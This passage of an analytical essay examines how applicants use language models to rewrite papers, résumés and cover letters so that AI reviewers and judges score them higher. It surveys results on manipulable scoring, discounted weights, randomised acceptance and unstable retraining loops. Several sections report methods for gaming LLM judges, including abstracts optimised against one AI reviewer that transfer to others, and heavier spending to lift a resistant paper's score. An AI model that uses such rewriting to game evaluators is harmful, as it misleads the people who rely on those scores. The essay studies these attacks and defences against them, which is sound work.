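Automated measures of peer-review quality have a similar weakness. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested 29 of them on 4,044 rewrites of human reviews that kept the reviewer's judgements and changed the wording. Scores shifted by a statistically significant amount under 23 of the measures. Even a tiny shift can be significant with so many rewrites, but only six measures passed a separate test of robustness.

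### How large reach is, and for whom

Rewriting now takes so little effort that effort hardly limits how much applicants can raise their scores. The main limit is how many points the available rewrites can add. Yang and colleagues' average gain of 1.21 points is about 13% of the range of a 1-to-10 scale. In the 0-to-100 example, the scorer could offset a uniform gain of up to 40 points by raising its threshold, and no average gain in these experiments comes close to that share of its scale.

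The example is too optimistic in one respect, because it spreads applicants evenly across the scale, while real papers cluster. In Yang and colleagues' study, papers started with average scores between 3.8 and 5.1, depending on the reviewer. A weak accept is a 6, so a gain of one point covers much of the distance to it.

Differences in reach between applicants are harder to correct for than reach they all share. In the example, no threshold fully corrects for a gain that only half of the applicants make. If that gain is 13 points, at least 6.5% of all applicants are misjudged. The experiments suggest that such differences are common. Opus 4.8 raised paper scores and GPT-5.5 barely did, even though both are expensive, capable models. In direct comparisons between cover letters, where the judge also saw the CV, letters rewritten by Gemini 3.5 Flash won 56% of the time and those by Llama-3.1-8B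 won 36%. Spending more can also increase the gain. Li, Zhang and colleagues spent about 17 times as much on one paper that had resisted the usual attack, and its gain grew from roughly 0.5 points to 1.5.

Rewriting would harm accuracy even more if it helped weak applicants most. Abstract rewriting succeeded for more than half of the papers that the AI reviewer had clearly rejected and for fewer than 30% of borderline ones, but a low first score is partly bad luck, and an unlucky paper tends to do better when a model reviews it again. Li, Wang and colleagues also found that lower-rated papers gained more when they grouped papers by the AI's first score, but they found no consistent trend when they grouped them by human ratings. I find the grouping by human ratings more convincing, because those ratings don't depend on the luck of the first AI review.

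Real applicants, unlike those in the theory, also can't be sure which changes will help. In Hatzel and colleagues' experiment, 22% of papers scored lower after even cosmetic editing. Practising on a different model or prompt gives some guidance, because abstracts that Li, Zhang and colleagues optimised for one reviewer also worked on others, though less often. An applicant who rewrites once has slightly favourable odds, which become much better if they can test many versions.

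### Whether facts limit the gain

Facts limit what wording can achieve, at least when the judge can see them. *Can AI Judge You?* measured how much qualifications matter to one judge, MiniMax-M3, which gave a résumé for a software job an average of 72.0 points out of 100. The score fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones, so each qualification was worth about three or four points. On the same scale, the best writer's advantage in Pagan and colleagues' experiment was about 5 points when judges saw only the letter, and just over 1 point when they also saw the CV. The choice of writer was therefore worth slightly more than one qualification without the CV, and less than half of one with it. The comparison is crude, because *Can AI Judge You?* also found that a given score means different things from different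 models.

Rewriting a paper has a similar limit. Yang and colleagues found that gains levelled off at scores of around 5.0 to 5.5 when a paper had a concrete gap in its experiments, such as results from only one dataset. Better presentation could bring such a paper close to acceptance but usually couldn't get it accepted.

However, this limit depends on the judge noticing what is missing. The paper whose score rose from 3 to 6 still had only two datasets, and the maths graders could see every line of the faulty solutions. Omissions are easier to notice in a CV because a model can easily compare the listed jobs and qualifications with the advertisement. Flaws in a proof or an experiment take more work to find, and a persuasive description of the result can more easily sway the judge.

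## Giving less weight to what applicants can change

A higher threshold can't fully correct for rewriting that helps some applicants more than others. A scorer can also make its decisions depend less on the score, which leaves applicants with less to gain from raising it. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how much a scorer should reduce this dependence. Their scorer gives each applicant a number, such as a rating, instead of accepting or rejecting them, and aims to make that number as close as possible to the applicant's quality.

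Each applicant has a natural quality *q*, which is the score they would get without gaming, and a gaming ability *g*, which is how much they can raise the score for a given incentive. The scorer sees only the final score *x* and estimates quality as *wx* plus a constant, where *w* is the weight it gives the score. Each extra point of *x* adds *w* to the estimate but takes the applicant more effort than the point before. The applicant therefore stops sooner when the weight is low:

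*x* = *q* + *mwg*

The number *m* describes how easily applicants in general can manipulate the score, or how much a good result matters to them.

### Lost information and misallocation

Frankel and Kartik measure the scorer's loss as the average squared difference between its estimate and the applicant's quality, and split it into two parts. Lost information is the error that would remain even if the scorer made the best linear use of the scores it received. Misallocation is the extra error from giving those scores any other weight.

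A scorer that studies scores from before anyone gamed them will choose a weight of 1, the naive weight. Once applicants respond to that weight, it no longer fits the data. The stable weight fits the scores that result from using it, so it involves no misallocation. The best weight, called the commitment solution, gives the lowest total loss after applicants have responded.

The table below uses illustrative numbers, with *q* and *g* uncorrelated and each with a variance of 1. If the scorer sets the constant so that its estimates are right on average, its loss is

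(1 − *w*)² + *m*²*w*⁴

Here (1 − *w*)² comes from understating real differences in quality, and *m*²*w*⁴ comes from differences in gaming.

| *m* | Weight | Lost information | Misallocation | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (naive) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.68 (stable) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.59 (best) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1 (naive) | 0.90 | 8.10 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 0.40 (stable) | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
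| 3 | 0.33 (best) | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

Ignoring the score and giving everyone the average rating would give a loss of 1. The naive weight's loss is no lower when *m* is 1, and is nine times as high when *m* is 3.

The best weight is below the stable one because a small cut from the stable weight reduces lost information much more than it adds misallocation. When *m* is 1, lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.67 reduces lost information by about 0.006 and adds only about 0.0004 of misallocation. Each further cut reduces lost information by about the same amount but adds more misallocation, and the two effects balance at 0.59. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is below every positive stable weight, whether or not quality and gaming ability are correlated.

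Most of the benefit in these examples comes from abandoning the naive weight. Moving from the stable weight to the best one reduces the loss by only 9% when *m* is 1 and 7% when *m* is 3. Commitment can matter far more if weaker applicants are better at gaming. Frankel and Kartik show an extreme case in which using the stable weight is barely better than ignoring the score, while the best weight gives almost perfectly accurate estimates. The best weight can even be above 1. This can happen when gaming predictably helps weak applicants most, which pushes scores closer together without changing their order. A higher weight then spreads the estimates out again.

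### When equal gaming is harmless

If everyone has the same gaming ability, the scorer loses no information. Suppose *m* and the weight are both 1 and every applicant has a gaming ability of 2. Every score rises by 2, so the scorer can lower the constant by 2, keep the weight the same, and recover each applicant's quality exactly. In this theory, the damage comes from differences in how much applicants can raise their scores.

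Rewriting by a language model differs from this kind of gaming in how much effort it takes and how many points it can add. The linear model assumes that applicants game less when the weight is lower, which makes sense if each extra point takes effort. If rewriting takes no effort but can add only a limited number of points, applicants will take the whole gain at any positive weight. Suppose those gains have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to quality. The best weight and the stable weight are then both 0.5. The scorer should still discount the score, as it would any noisy measurement, but gains nothing by committing to a lower weight than the data justify.

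Rewriting can also replace an applicant's style instead of adding to it. In the linear formula, *q* always remains in the score, however much noise gaming adds. Suppose instead that everyone uses the same model, only a fraction of the original differences between applicants remains, and the AI judge's own randomness adds a variance of 0.1. With the best weight, the scorer's loss is 0.09 if all the differences remain, 0.29 if half do and 0.91 if a tenth do. Changing the constant can't restore the differences that rewriting removed. Applicants whose writing was weakest have the most to gain from a common style, so equal access to a model doesn't guarantee equal gains.

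An employer may also want people who are good at gaming, for instance in a job that consists largely of writing with language models. Frankel and Kartik allow for this by having the scorer estimate a mixture of natural quality and gaming ability. If the two are uncorrelated, the best weight rises above the stable weight once gaming ability makes up more than 38% of the mixture when *m* is 1, or 57% when *m* is 3. An employer therefore has to decide whether skill with a language model is part of the job before deciding how much to discount a polished letter.

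### Several features and one score

An application usually has several parts, some easier to change than others. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies an intermediary that combines several features into a score for someone else to use. Its main example is FICO, the company behind the leading US credit score. A recruitment-software company would play a similar role if it marked a CV, a cover letter and a set of test answers, and gave the recruiter only the total.

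Applicants game each feature in proportion to its weight and to their ability to game it. When the errors in different features are unrelated, a feature deserves more weight the more precisely it measures quality and the less applicants differ in their ability to game it. But no feature's weight falls to zero, because even an easily manipulated feature carries some information, and a small weight gives applicants little reason to distort it.

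Ball compares three situations. In one, the recruiter sees every feature and makes the best use of them after applicants have responded. In another, the intermediary commits to a scoring formula and the recruiter sees only the total. In the last, the recruiter commits to a decision rule. Ball's running example has two features that would be equally accurate without gaming, and the table uses the version in which gaming ability varies twice as much on the second. The paper's equations then give these weights and losses:

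| Commitment | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Intermediary commits to a score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| Recruiter commits to a decision rule | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

The intermediary gives less weight to the feature that applicants game more unequally and more weight to the other one. Lowering both weights wouldn't work, because the recruiter would learn that differences in quality were larger than the scores suggested and would react more strongly to each point. Given the same applications, a recruiter who could see both features would prefer weights of 0.335 and 0.289, but a recruiter who sees only the total can't apply them.

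These gains are tiny. Without gaming, both weights would be a third and the loss would be 0.333, so full commitment recovers only about a twentieth of the accuracy lost to gaming. The gain would be larger in other cases, but the example suggests that an employer should put more effort into finding features that applicants can't easily change than into calculating the ideal discount for the ones they can.

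An AI judge that reads a whole application at once has no explicit weight for style. An employer could instead ask the judge for separate marks for employment history, test answers and the letter, and combine them with its own weights. Showing the judge more evidence can have a similar effect. In Pagan and colleagues' experiment, the best letter-writing model lost most of its advantage when judges also saw the CV.

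### Estimating the weights in the field

The Kenyan phone experiment tested rules of this kind on real people. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), a revised version of their earlier paper, describes how the researchers chose the weights. They first paid people to change one behaviour at a time, which showed how easy each behaviour was to change and how much people differed in their ability to change it. They then chose the weights that would best predict income or intelligence after people had responded to those weights.

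Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. Behaviours that were easy to change on average also produced the largest differences between people, so the theory would discount them most.

The standard rule for identifying high earners added 0.625 US cents to the payment for each outgoing call and took off 0.395 cents for each text sent. The rule designed to account for gaming cut the weight on calls by 13% and the weight on texts by 73%, because texts were much easier to change. It also dropped incoming texts and used texts sent or received in the evening instead. In simulations, excluding the behaviours that were easiest to manipulate sometimes worked less well, because it discarded useful information.

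In the final weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as high earners. When they could see the rule, the typical error in the payments was $3.48 under the adjusted rule, 5% lower than the $3.68 under the standard one. When they couldn't see it, the difference was under 1%. Across all the characteristics the researchers tried to predict, the improvement under full disclosure was 12%. This version of the paper gives estimates of the harm from disclosure of 17% for standard rules and 6% for adjusted ones, both lower than in the 2020 version.

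The experiment is good evidence that an employer could estimate such weights, but weaker evidence about how much they would help. The income comparison under disclosure is based on 90 weekly observations for one rule and 74 for the other. The phone data also explained less than 3% of the variation in income, so there was little accuracy for the weights to preserve.

An employer could run a similar test by paying past applicants to revise one part of an application at a time and measuring how much the gains vary. Asking experts is cheaper but less reliable. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how participants would respond. The difficulty of changing each behaviour implied by their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experimental estimates.

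### Accepting some applicants at random

When the decision is to accept or reject, a scorer can reduce the reward for gaming by making the chance of acceptance rise gradually with the score, as the lottery in the 0-to-100 example did. Braverman and Garg (2020) give a simpler case in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*. Half of the applicants score 1 and are unqualified, and half score 2 and are qualified. Raising a score from 1 to 2 takes effort worth half as much to an applicant as acceptance. A rule without randomness is right only 50% of the time, because everyone who scores 1 will move to 2 if that guarantees acceptance. If the scorer accepts everyone who scores 2 and a random half of those who score 1, nobody gains by moving, and the scorer is right 75% of the time.

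They also prove a more general result about efficiency, which they define as accuracy minus the effort that qualified applicants spend on gaming. For a broad class of cost functions, some rule with the highest possible efficiency gives nobody a reason to change their submission. The proof starts with any rule *f*, where *f(y)* is the chance of acceptance with submission *y*, and replaces it with

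*g(x)* = max { *f(y)* − *c(x, y)* }

The maximum is over all possible submissions *y*. Applicants who don't change anything get the best chance they could have reached, minus the effort of reaching it. This resembles the earlier method of scoring the best version within reach, with a deduction for the effort saved. It relies on counting applicants' effort at full value, and can fail if the scorer gives less weight to their effort than to accuracy.

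In one of Braverman and Garg's examples, a randomized rule separates applicants who can copy each other for free, but only because of how the applicants break a tie. Applicants at level 1 are unqualified, and those at levels 2 and 3 are qualified. Moving between levels 1 and 2 is free, while moving up to level 3 costs 0.9 of the value of acceptance. The scorer accepts everyone at level 3, nobody at level 2 and a tenth of those at level 1. Braverman and Garg have the level 2 applicants move to level 3 and the level 1 applicants stay where they are, which makes the rule about 97% accurate. But both groups get a net benefit of 0.1 from either level 1 or level 3, so they have no reason to choose differently. The example therefore gives an employer no way to tell apart two people who can produce each other's letters.

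Randomness doesn't help in Ball's model, at least with linear scores, because applicants respond to the average effect of each point. Random variation around that average adds errors without discouraging gaming. In Braverman and Garg's model, by contrast, randomness replaces a sudden jump from rejection to acceptance with smaller steps.

A scorer can also use randomness to learn. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, study a scorer that draws a rule at random for each new applicant and announces it before the applicant responds. Sometimes the scorer announces that it will accept whatever the applicant submits. That applicant has no reason to change anything, so the scorer sees a truthful submission and can work out how its other rules would have handled it.

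With *T* applicants and *n* candidate rules, the expected number of errors beyond those of the best single rule grows no faster than √(*T* log *n*). For 10,000 applicants and 100 rules, that expression is about 215, compared with about 1,900 for the best earlier guarantee, ignoring constant factors. If one of the candidate rules is perfect, however, even a randomised method will, in the worst case and with enough applicants, make at least a number of errors proportional to the number of changes available to each applicant. Language models make that number enormous, so an employer would be unlikely to have enough applicants to reach this limit.

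The method is hard to use in hiring, because the scorer must know which changes each applicant could make, and the applicant must see the drawn rule before writing. If the scorer keeps the draw secret, its extra errors can keep growing in proportion to the number of applicants, according to earlier work cited by Hutton and colleagues. The guarantee is also only relative to the best available rule, which may itself be inaccurate when everyone can rewrite freely.

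### The temptation to use the information

A scorer that commits to a low weight will later have a reason to raise it. In the example where *m* is 1, applicants who expect a weight of 0.59 game their scores less, which makes 0.74 the best weight for those scores. Switching to 0.74 after they have applied would cut the loss from 0.29 to 0.26. But if applicants expect the switch, they will game their scores more, and repeated retraining can lead back to the stable weight of 0.68.

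A scorer has a stronger temptation to break its promise when it accepts applicants at random. In Braverman and Garg's two-level example, nobody changes their score, so a scorer that has promised to accept half of the applicants at level 1 can see exactly who is unqualified. Rejecting them all would raise its accuracy from 75% to 100%. The next applicants at level 1 would then have no reason to trust the promise and would move to level 2. Braverman and Garg prove that any random rule more accurate than the best rule without randomness creates this temptation. Some employers may also be unable to use a lottery, since the law can require them to treat identical applications the same way.

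Competition makes such promises harder to keep. An employer that discounts letters more than the evidence justifies makes worse choices among its current applicants. Any reduction in gaming also benefits its competitors, and a small employer has little effect on how people write. Frankel and Kartik therefore treat the stable weight as their prediction for a competitive market, and suggest that more competition among colleges could make admissions less accurate.

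Lotteries at several employers also raise an unqualified applicant's overall chance of an offer. With an independent 50% chance at each of two employers, the applicant has a 75% chance of at least one offer. The right probability for each employer therefore depends on how many others use lotteries, so employers would have to coordinate.

A shared scoring service could solve part of this problem. In Ball's model, the recruiter sees only a total score, not the separate features, so it can't undo the intermediary's discount. Braverman and Garg similarly suggest restricting or blurring what the scorer sees, since it is easier to withhold information than to make someone ignore it. They give examples in which noisier features make decisions more accurate, and others in which noisier features reduce differences in accuracy between groups that differ in how easily they can game the features. But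 the employer would have to give up the letters, because otherwise it could run its own AI judge on them and restore whatever weight the service took away. Ball also leaves open whether competing services could keep their commitments.

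## Retraining the scorer on applications written for it

A scorer retrains when it raises its weight because this year's applications justify a higher one. It is fitting a new rule to data that the old rule helped to produce. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the general theory of this process. The theory uses only a distribution map, *D(θ)*, which gives the population of applications and true qualities that appears once the scorer deploys a rule with settings *θ*, so it doesn't require an explanation of why the data change. The settings can be a single threshold, a list of weights or the parameters of a neural network.

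Let *ℓ(z; θ)* be the loss from using the rule on one application *z*, whose true quality is part of *z*. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the rule itself brings about:

PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ(z; θ)*], with *z* drawn from *D(θ)*

The settings appear twice because a new rule changes both how the scorer judges a given application and which applications arrive. A performative optimum is a rule with the lowest performative risk. A stable point is a rule that performs at least as well as any other on the data that result from using it, so retraining on those data returns the same rule.

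Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. Each draw from *D(θ)* pairs an applicant's best response to *θ* with the true label of their original submission. The performative optimum is then the commitment solution. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) matches stable points to Nash equilibria, in which neither side gains by changing only its own behaviour.

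### How retraining can stop at the wrong rule

Suppose applicants in the 0-to-100 example can fake up to 20 points. After each round, everyone's true quality is revealed, and the scorer's threshold is reset to the whole number that would have made the fewest errors. The threshold starts at 60. Everyone who began between 40 and 60 scores exactly 60, so a threshold of 61 would have made far fewer errors. Applicants respond by scoring 61, and the threshold rises by a point each round until it reaches 70. It stops there because the applicants who score exactly 70 began between 50 and 70, and half of them are qualified, so excluding them would not reduce errors. Accuracy is then 90%, although a threshold of 80 would classify everyone correctly.

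The scorer's data doesn't show this. On the applications that arrive under a threshold of 70, a threshold of 80 looks only 80% accurate, because it would reject many qualified people who had no reason to score higher. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason, in a survey that shares its main title, *Performative Prediction*, with the original paper. One round of data and one refit are enough to check that a rule is stable, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing which applications every other rule would attract.

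The two solutions can also differ when nobody games anything. Perdomo and colleagues give an example of a partly self-fulfilling prediction, adapted here to hiring with illustrative numbers. One type of recruit succeeds 70% of the time and another 30%. Managers give better assignments to recruits with high predictions, so each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50% raises or lowers the true chance of success by a quarter of a point. The stable rule predicts about 77% and 23%, which match the true rates. The optimum exaggerates, predicting 90% and 10% when the true rates are 80% and 20%. Its average squared error is still lower, at 0.170 compared with 0.179 for the stable rule, because it makes recruits' outcomes more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. An employer might reasonably prefer the stable rule despite its larger error, since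 the optimum lowers the second type's chance of success from 30% to 20%.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss and the applicants' response are both well behaved. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in *θ* at a rate of at least *α*, like a bowl with no flat bottom. Each set of data then has one best rule, and a small disturbance can't move it far. The loss must also be smooth, meaning that moving one data point by a distance *d* changes the slope of the loss in *θ* by at most *βd*, so a slight edit to an application has only a slight effect on the rule.

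The remaining condition limits the response. Changing the rule by a distance *d* must move the data by at most *λd*, where *λ* is called the sensitivity. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one population into the other. Convergence requires

*ρ* = *λβ*/*α* < 1

If two rules are a distance *d* apart, the data they bring about differ by at most *λd*, so the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most *βλd*. Because the loss curves at a rate of at least *α*, the rules that best fit the two sets of data are at most *βλd*/*α*, or *ρd*, apart. When *ρ* is below 1, each round of retraining therefore brings any two rules closer together, and every starting rule converges to the same stable point. After *k* rounds, at most a fraction *ρᵏ* of the original distance remains. Ten rounds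 remove at least 99.9% of it when *ρ* is 0.5, but can leave 35% when *ρ* is 0.9.

A weak response also keeps the stable rule close to the optimal one. If the loss changes by at most *K* times the distance a data point moves, the two rules are at most 2*Kλ*/*α* apart. The theorem doesn't cover the creeping threshold, because it requires a curved loss function and a count of errors changes in jumps.

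Retraining can fail to settle if any one of the conditions is missing. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender that repeatedly refitted a credit score to 18,357 real records, while borrowers adjusted three of the ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the borrowers responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. The sensitivity in this simulation doubles when changing a feature takes half as much effort. The borrowers' responses came from a formula, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but doesn't show how real borrowers behave.

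### Cheaper gaming makes retraining unstable

Frankel and Kartik mention a designer who keeps adjusting a rule until it fits the data it produces. Their linear model makes it possible to follow that designer round by round. The calculation here is an illustration, again with natural quality and gaming ability uncorrelated and each with a variance of 1. If applicants responded to an old weight, the weight that best fits their scores is

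new weight = 1 / (1 + *m*² × old weight²)

*m* is higher when gaming is easier. The table starts from the naive weight of 1. In its last column, the scorer fits each new weight to the applications from all past rounds, not just the latest, after subtracting each round's average score.

| Round | *m* = 1 | *m* = 3 | *m* = 3, all past rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
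| 3 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

When *m* is 1, the weight swings above and below about 0.68, by less each time, until it settles there. When *m* is 3, it ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. At the high weight, applicants game so much that the scores become nearly useless, so retraining lowers the weight. Applicants then stop gaming, the scores look trustworthy again, and retraining raises the weight.

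Retraining stops settling at the stable weight *w* once *m* passes 2. Near *w*, each round multiplies the remaining error by −2(1 − *w*), so the error shrinks only if *w* is above one half, and *w* falls to one half when *m* reaches 2. For larger *m*, a stable weight still exists (about 0.40 when *m* is 3), but retraining moves away from it. The two weights in the cycle always add up to 1, and their product is 1/*m*².

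When *m* is 3, the scorer's average loss over the cycle is 3.0, even if it gets the constant right every time. Its average loss would be 0.60 at the stable weight and 1 if it ignored the scores.

If *m* were known, solving one equation would give the stable weight without retraining. Rules with many settings have no such shortcut in general. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a stable point is PPAD-complete once *ρ* exceeds 1 by a small margin that depends on the precision required. The problem is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which no fast method is known. The result holds even when the loss is a simple squared distance and the data shift in proportion to the settings. Adding a penalty on large settings would raise *α* and force *ρ* below 1, but they warn that a strong enough penalty may remove the meaningful equilibria along with the instability.

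### Stability for any kind of response

For some responses, no stable rule exists. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecast between 0 and 1 produces an outcome of 0 if it is at least one half and an outcome of 1 otherwise. A published forecast that a course will be overcrowded could behave this way, because students avoid the course when the forecast is high and enroll when it is low. Refitting the forecast to the latest outcome makes it alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

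Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this by letting the scorer randomise. They start from no-regret algorithms, which update a rule after every round and, over many rounds, have an average loss hardly higher than that of the best single rule chosen with hindsight. If the scorer keeps every rule the algorithm has produced and draws one at random each time, the mixture is stable on average, meaning that no single rule would have done much better on the data the mixture produces. The proof allows people to respond in any way, because a no-regret guarantee holds even when the data depend on the rule in use. After *T* rounds, the remaining advantage of the best single rule is at most proportional to 1/√*T* for convex losses, and to (log *T*)/*T* for strongly convex ones.

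Refitting to all past data is a no-regret algorithm when the loss is strongly convex. In the overcrowding example, its forecasts approach one half, which is also the optimum. In the linear model, it removes the cycle, as the last column of the table shows, and the weight keeps rising towards 0.40. The alternating weights don't form a stable mixture, because a constant weight of 0.22 would have had a loss of 0.78 on the same applications, compared with 3.0 for the alternating weights.

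This kind of stability is weaker than the original because the guarantee holds only on average, and each rule in the mixture may perform poorly on its own data. It also assumes that people respond to the rule the scorer has drawn, whereas a job applicant who writes before the draw can respond only to the mixture. Stability does not imply a low loss either. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier worst-case examples in which the stable solution has the highest performative risk of all.

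Slow convergence is a practical obstacle. At the 1/√*T* rate, getting ten times closer to stability takes a hundred times as many rounds. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that achieves the same gain with a fixed number of extra deployments for each setting in the rule, and proves that no method can do much better when the scorer wants high precision. When *ρ* is at most 1, the scorer can also average the settings of the resulting mixture to get a single stable rule. Even with this method, a rule with ten weights would need tens of deployments. A social media platform might manage that in a year or two, but an employer that revises its rule once a year would need decades.

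### Which signals retraining comes to favour

Retraining might also teach a scorer to predict its own influence. Suppose managers rate new recruits partly on their work and partly on the score they arrived with. A scorer that learns from those ratings is learning partly from itself. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies outcomes of this form:

average outcome = *r* × signal + *b* × prediction

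The signal is a part of the outcome that the model doesn't affect, such as the quality of the work. With squared loss, retraining replaces each prediction with the average outcome it produced. If *r* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.9, the scorer's influence is nine times as strong as the signal's, but each round still removes a tenth of the remaining error. After 20 rounds, 12% of the error is left, and with further rounds the predictions converge to the signal.

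If *b* is 1 or more, this process doesn't converge. Hardt adds a penalty on large predictions, which divides every new prediction by 1 + *δ*, and the process then converges for any positive *b* below 1 + *δ*. With *b* at 3 and *δ* at 6, for example, each round reduces the error to 43% of its previous size, and the final predictions are a quarter of *r* times the signal. These predictions are on the wrong scale but rank people correctly, which may be enough for a shortlist.

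This is encouraging for contaminated ratings, but it doesn't extend to gaming. Hardt lets the mix of applications change freely but assumes that an application with given features keeps the same underlying signal. Gaming violates that assumption. In the linear model, the best estimate of quality from a score involves dividing by 1 + *m*²*w*², so changing the weight changes the quality that a given score implies.

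When applicants game a scorer, retraining lowers the weight on features that no longer predict quality. In Ball's example, the feature that applicants gamed more unequally got the lower stable weight. This adjustment doesn't require a theory of gaming, but it does require data on how good the applicants were.

### How well the theory fits an AI judge

Very little of this has been tried on real populations. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a range of deployed models. Researchers either invent the whole distribution map, which gives the data that would result from deploying each model, or take a fixed dataset and add a formula for people's responses. Kehrenberg and colleagues also note that repeated retraining looks practical mainly where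 a simulation can easily supply the responses. With real people, each round may take years, because applicants need time to work out a new rule and the results take time to appear.

An employer that buys an AI judge as a service usually has no such retraining loop, because the vendor doesn't refit the model to that employer's hires. Instead, the employer edits the prompt or moves the cut-off, and the vendor switches model versions. These changes alter the rule but don't necessarily reduce the loss on the latest applications, so the theory predicts neither convergence nor a cycle. The theory applies more directly to whatever the employer does refit, such as the weight it gives the judge's score relative to an interview.

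Even then, the employer sees outcomes only for the people it accepts. Suppose the threshold in the 0-to-100 example is 90. Everyone accepted began at 70 or above and is qualified, so the employer has no evidence that the threshold is too high. It never learns about the qualified applicants who began between 60 and 70, a tenth of all applicants. If it had outcomes for everyone, retraining would lower the threshold at once. The employer could discover the mistake by accepting a few rejected applicants at random, though some of them would be bad hires.

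A single employer also only partly influences how its applicants write. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) describes the data as a mixture in which a share *a* comes from causes outside the scorer's control, such as other employers' rules or a new writing model. Retraining then pulls the rule towards the current stable point as long as (1 − *a*)*ρ* is below 1. If *ρ* is 3 and four-fifths of the data come from outside causes, for example, (1 − *a*)*ρ* is 0.6. But the stable point moves whenever the outside causes change, and the scorer's accumulated loss grows with how far the point moves. This weakens the case for refitting to all past data, since applications from before the latest writing models may reflect a market that no longer exists.

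The cycle in the linear model is probably not an immediate danger for AI judges. It occurs only if differences in gaming, at a weight of 1, are more than twice as large as real differences in quality. In Pagan and colleagues' experiment, even the gap between the best and worst writing models was less than half the gap between strong and moderate candidates. Retraining is even more stable when rewriting is effortless and its gain is limited, because the letters then don't depend on the weight, and the scorer reaches its stable weight in one round.

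The style of the letters is much less settled. When rewriting takes no effort, a slight preference for one wording is enough to make every applicant who uses a model switch to it, so a small change in the judge can cause a large jump in the applications. No finite sensitivity *λ* describes such a jump. A new model version could reverse the preference, and applicants with access to the same model could discover the change within a day, long before the employer knows how its last recruits performed.

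## Rewriting every application before it is scored

An employer that can't keep up with applicants' rewriting could rewrite every application itself. Suppose half the applicants in the 0-to-100 example have a model that adds 10 points to their scores, and the other half have none. Any threshold then misjudges at least 5% of all applicants. But if the employer runs every application through the same model, and a second rewrite adds nothing, everyone ends up with 10 extra points. A threshold of 70 then judges everyone correctly.

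*Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) uses an example of this kind to illustrate a scheme in which the employer rewrites each résumé and keeps the higher-scoring version. The paper's theory also covers rewriting whose results vary by chance, a variation that makes equal treatment harder to achieve.

### Style and fundamental features

In Hardt and colleagues' game, applicants know the rule, spend money or effort on each change, and get exactly the submission they aim for. Cohen and colleagues instead assume that rewriting takes no money or effort, that its result is random, and that applicants don't know the scoring rule or the threshold. Their applicants belong to two groups with equally good original résumés, but the privileged group has a better language model. The employer can't tell who belongs to which group or who has used a model, so it has to apply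 one rule to everybody.

Each applicant rewrites the résumé once and submits whichever version would score higher. To choose between them, the applicant must know something about the scoring rule. Cohen and colleagues argue that the better version is usually easy to spot. In their example, a project manager's résumé begins one paragraph with "Have skills in creating a prototype". GPT-4o's version has fuller sentences and a more professional vocabulary, and it scores 81.9 instead of 79.4. Some papers lost points after cosmetic editing, which suggests that other pairs may be harder to judge.

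The model splits a résumé into two kinds of feature. Fundamental features are facts about the applicant, such as years of experience, and style features describe how the résumé presents them. A rewrite keeps the facts and replaces the style:

*L*(old style, facts) = (new random style, facts)

The new style depends on the language model and on luck, but not on the old style. A clumsy résumé and a polished one with the same facts therefore have the same prospects once a given model has rewritten them. (The formal definition in the February 2025 preprint exchanges the symbols for the two kinds of feature, but the proofs work only if the facts stay and the style changes.)

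### Tests behind the model

Cohen and colleagues based these assumptions on tests with 50 qualified and 50 unqualified résumés. A résumé counted as qualified if the person's occupation matched the advertisement. Eight language models rewrote the résumés. Resume Matcher, an open-source program, scored every version by how closely its words matched the job description.

The gains depended on the model and the job. In a larger set of 520 résumés, GPT-4o raised the scores of 75%, while Mixtral-8x7B, a smaller open model, raised only about half. Rewriting therefore carried a real risk of a lower score. For design jobs, qualified applicants gained the most. For product-management jobs at Apple and Yelp, qualified and unqualified résumés had similar median scores, and the newer, more expensive models raised both.

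Rewriting also changed how applicants compared with each other. The correlation between applicants' original scores and their scores after Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote their résumés was 0.73 for a product-management job at DoorDash, a delivery company, and 0.85 for a design job at Google. Nearly every model made the résumés more alike.

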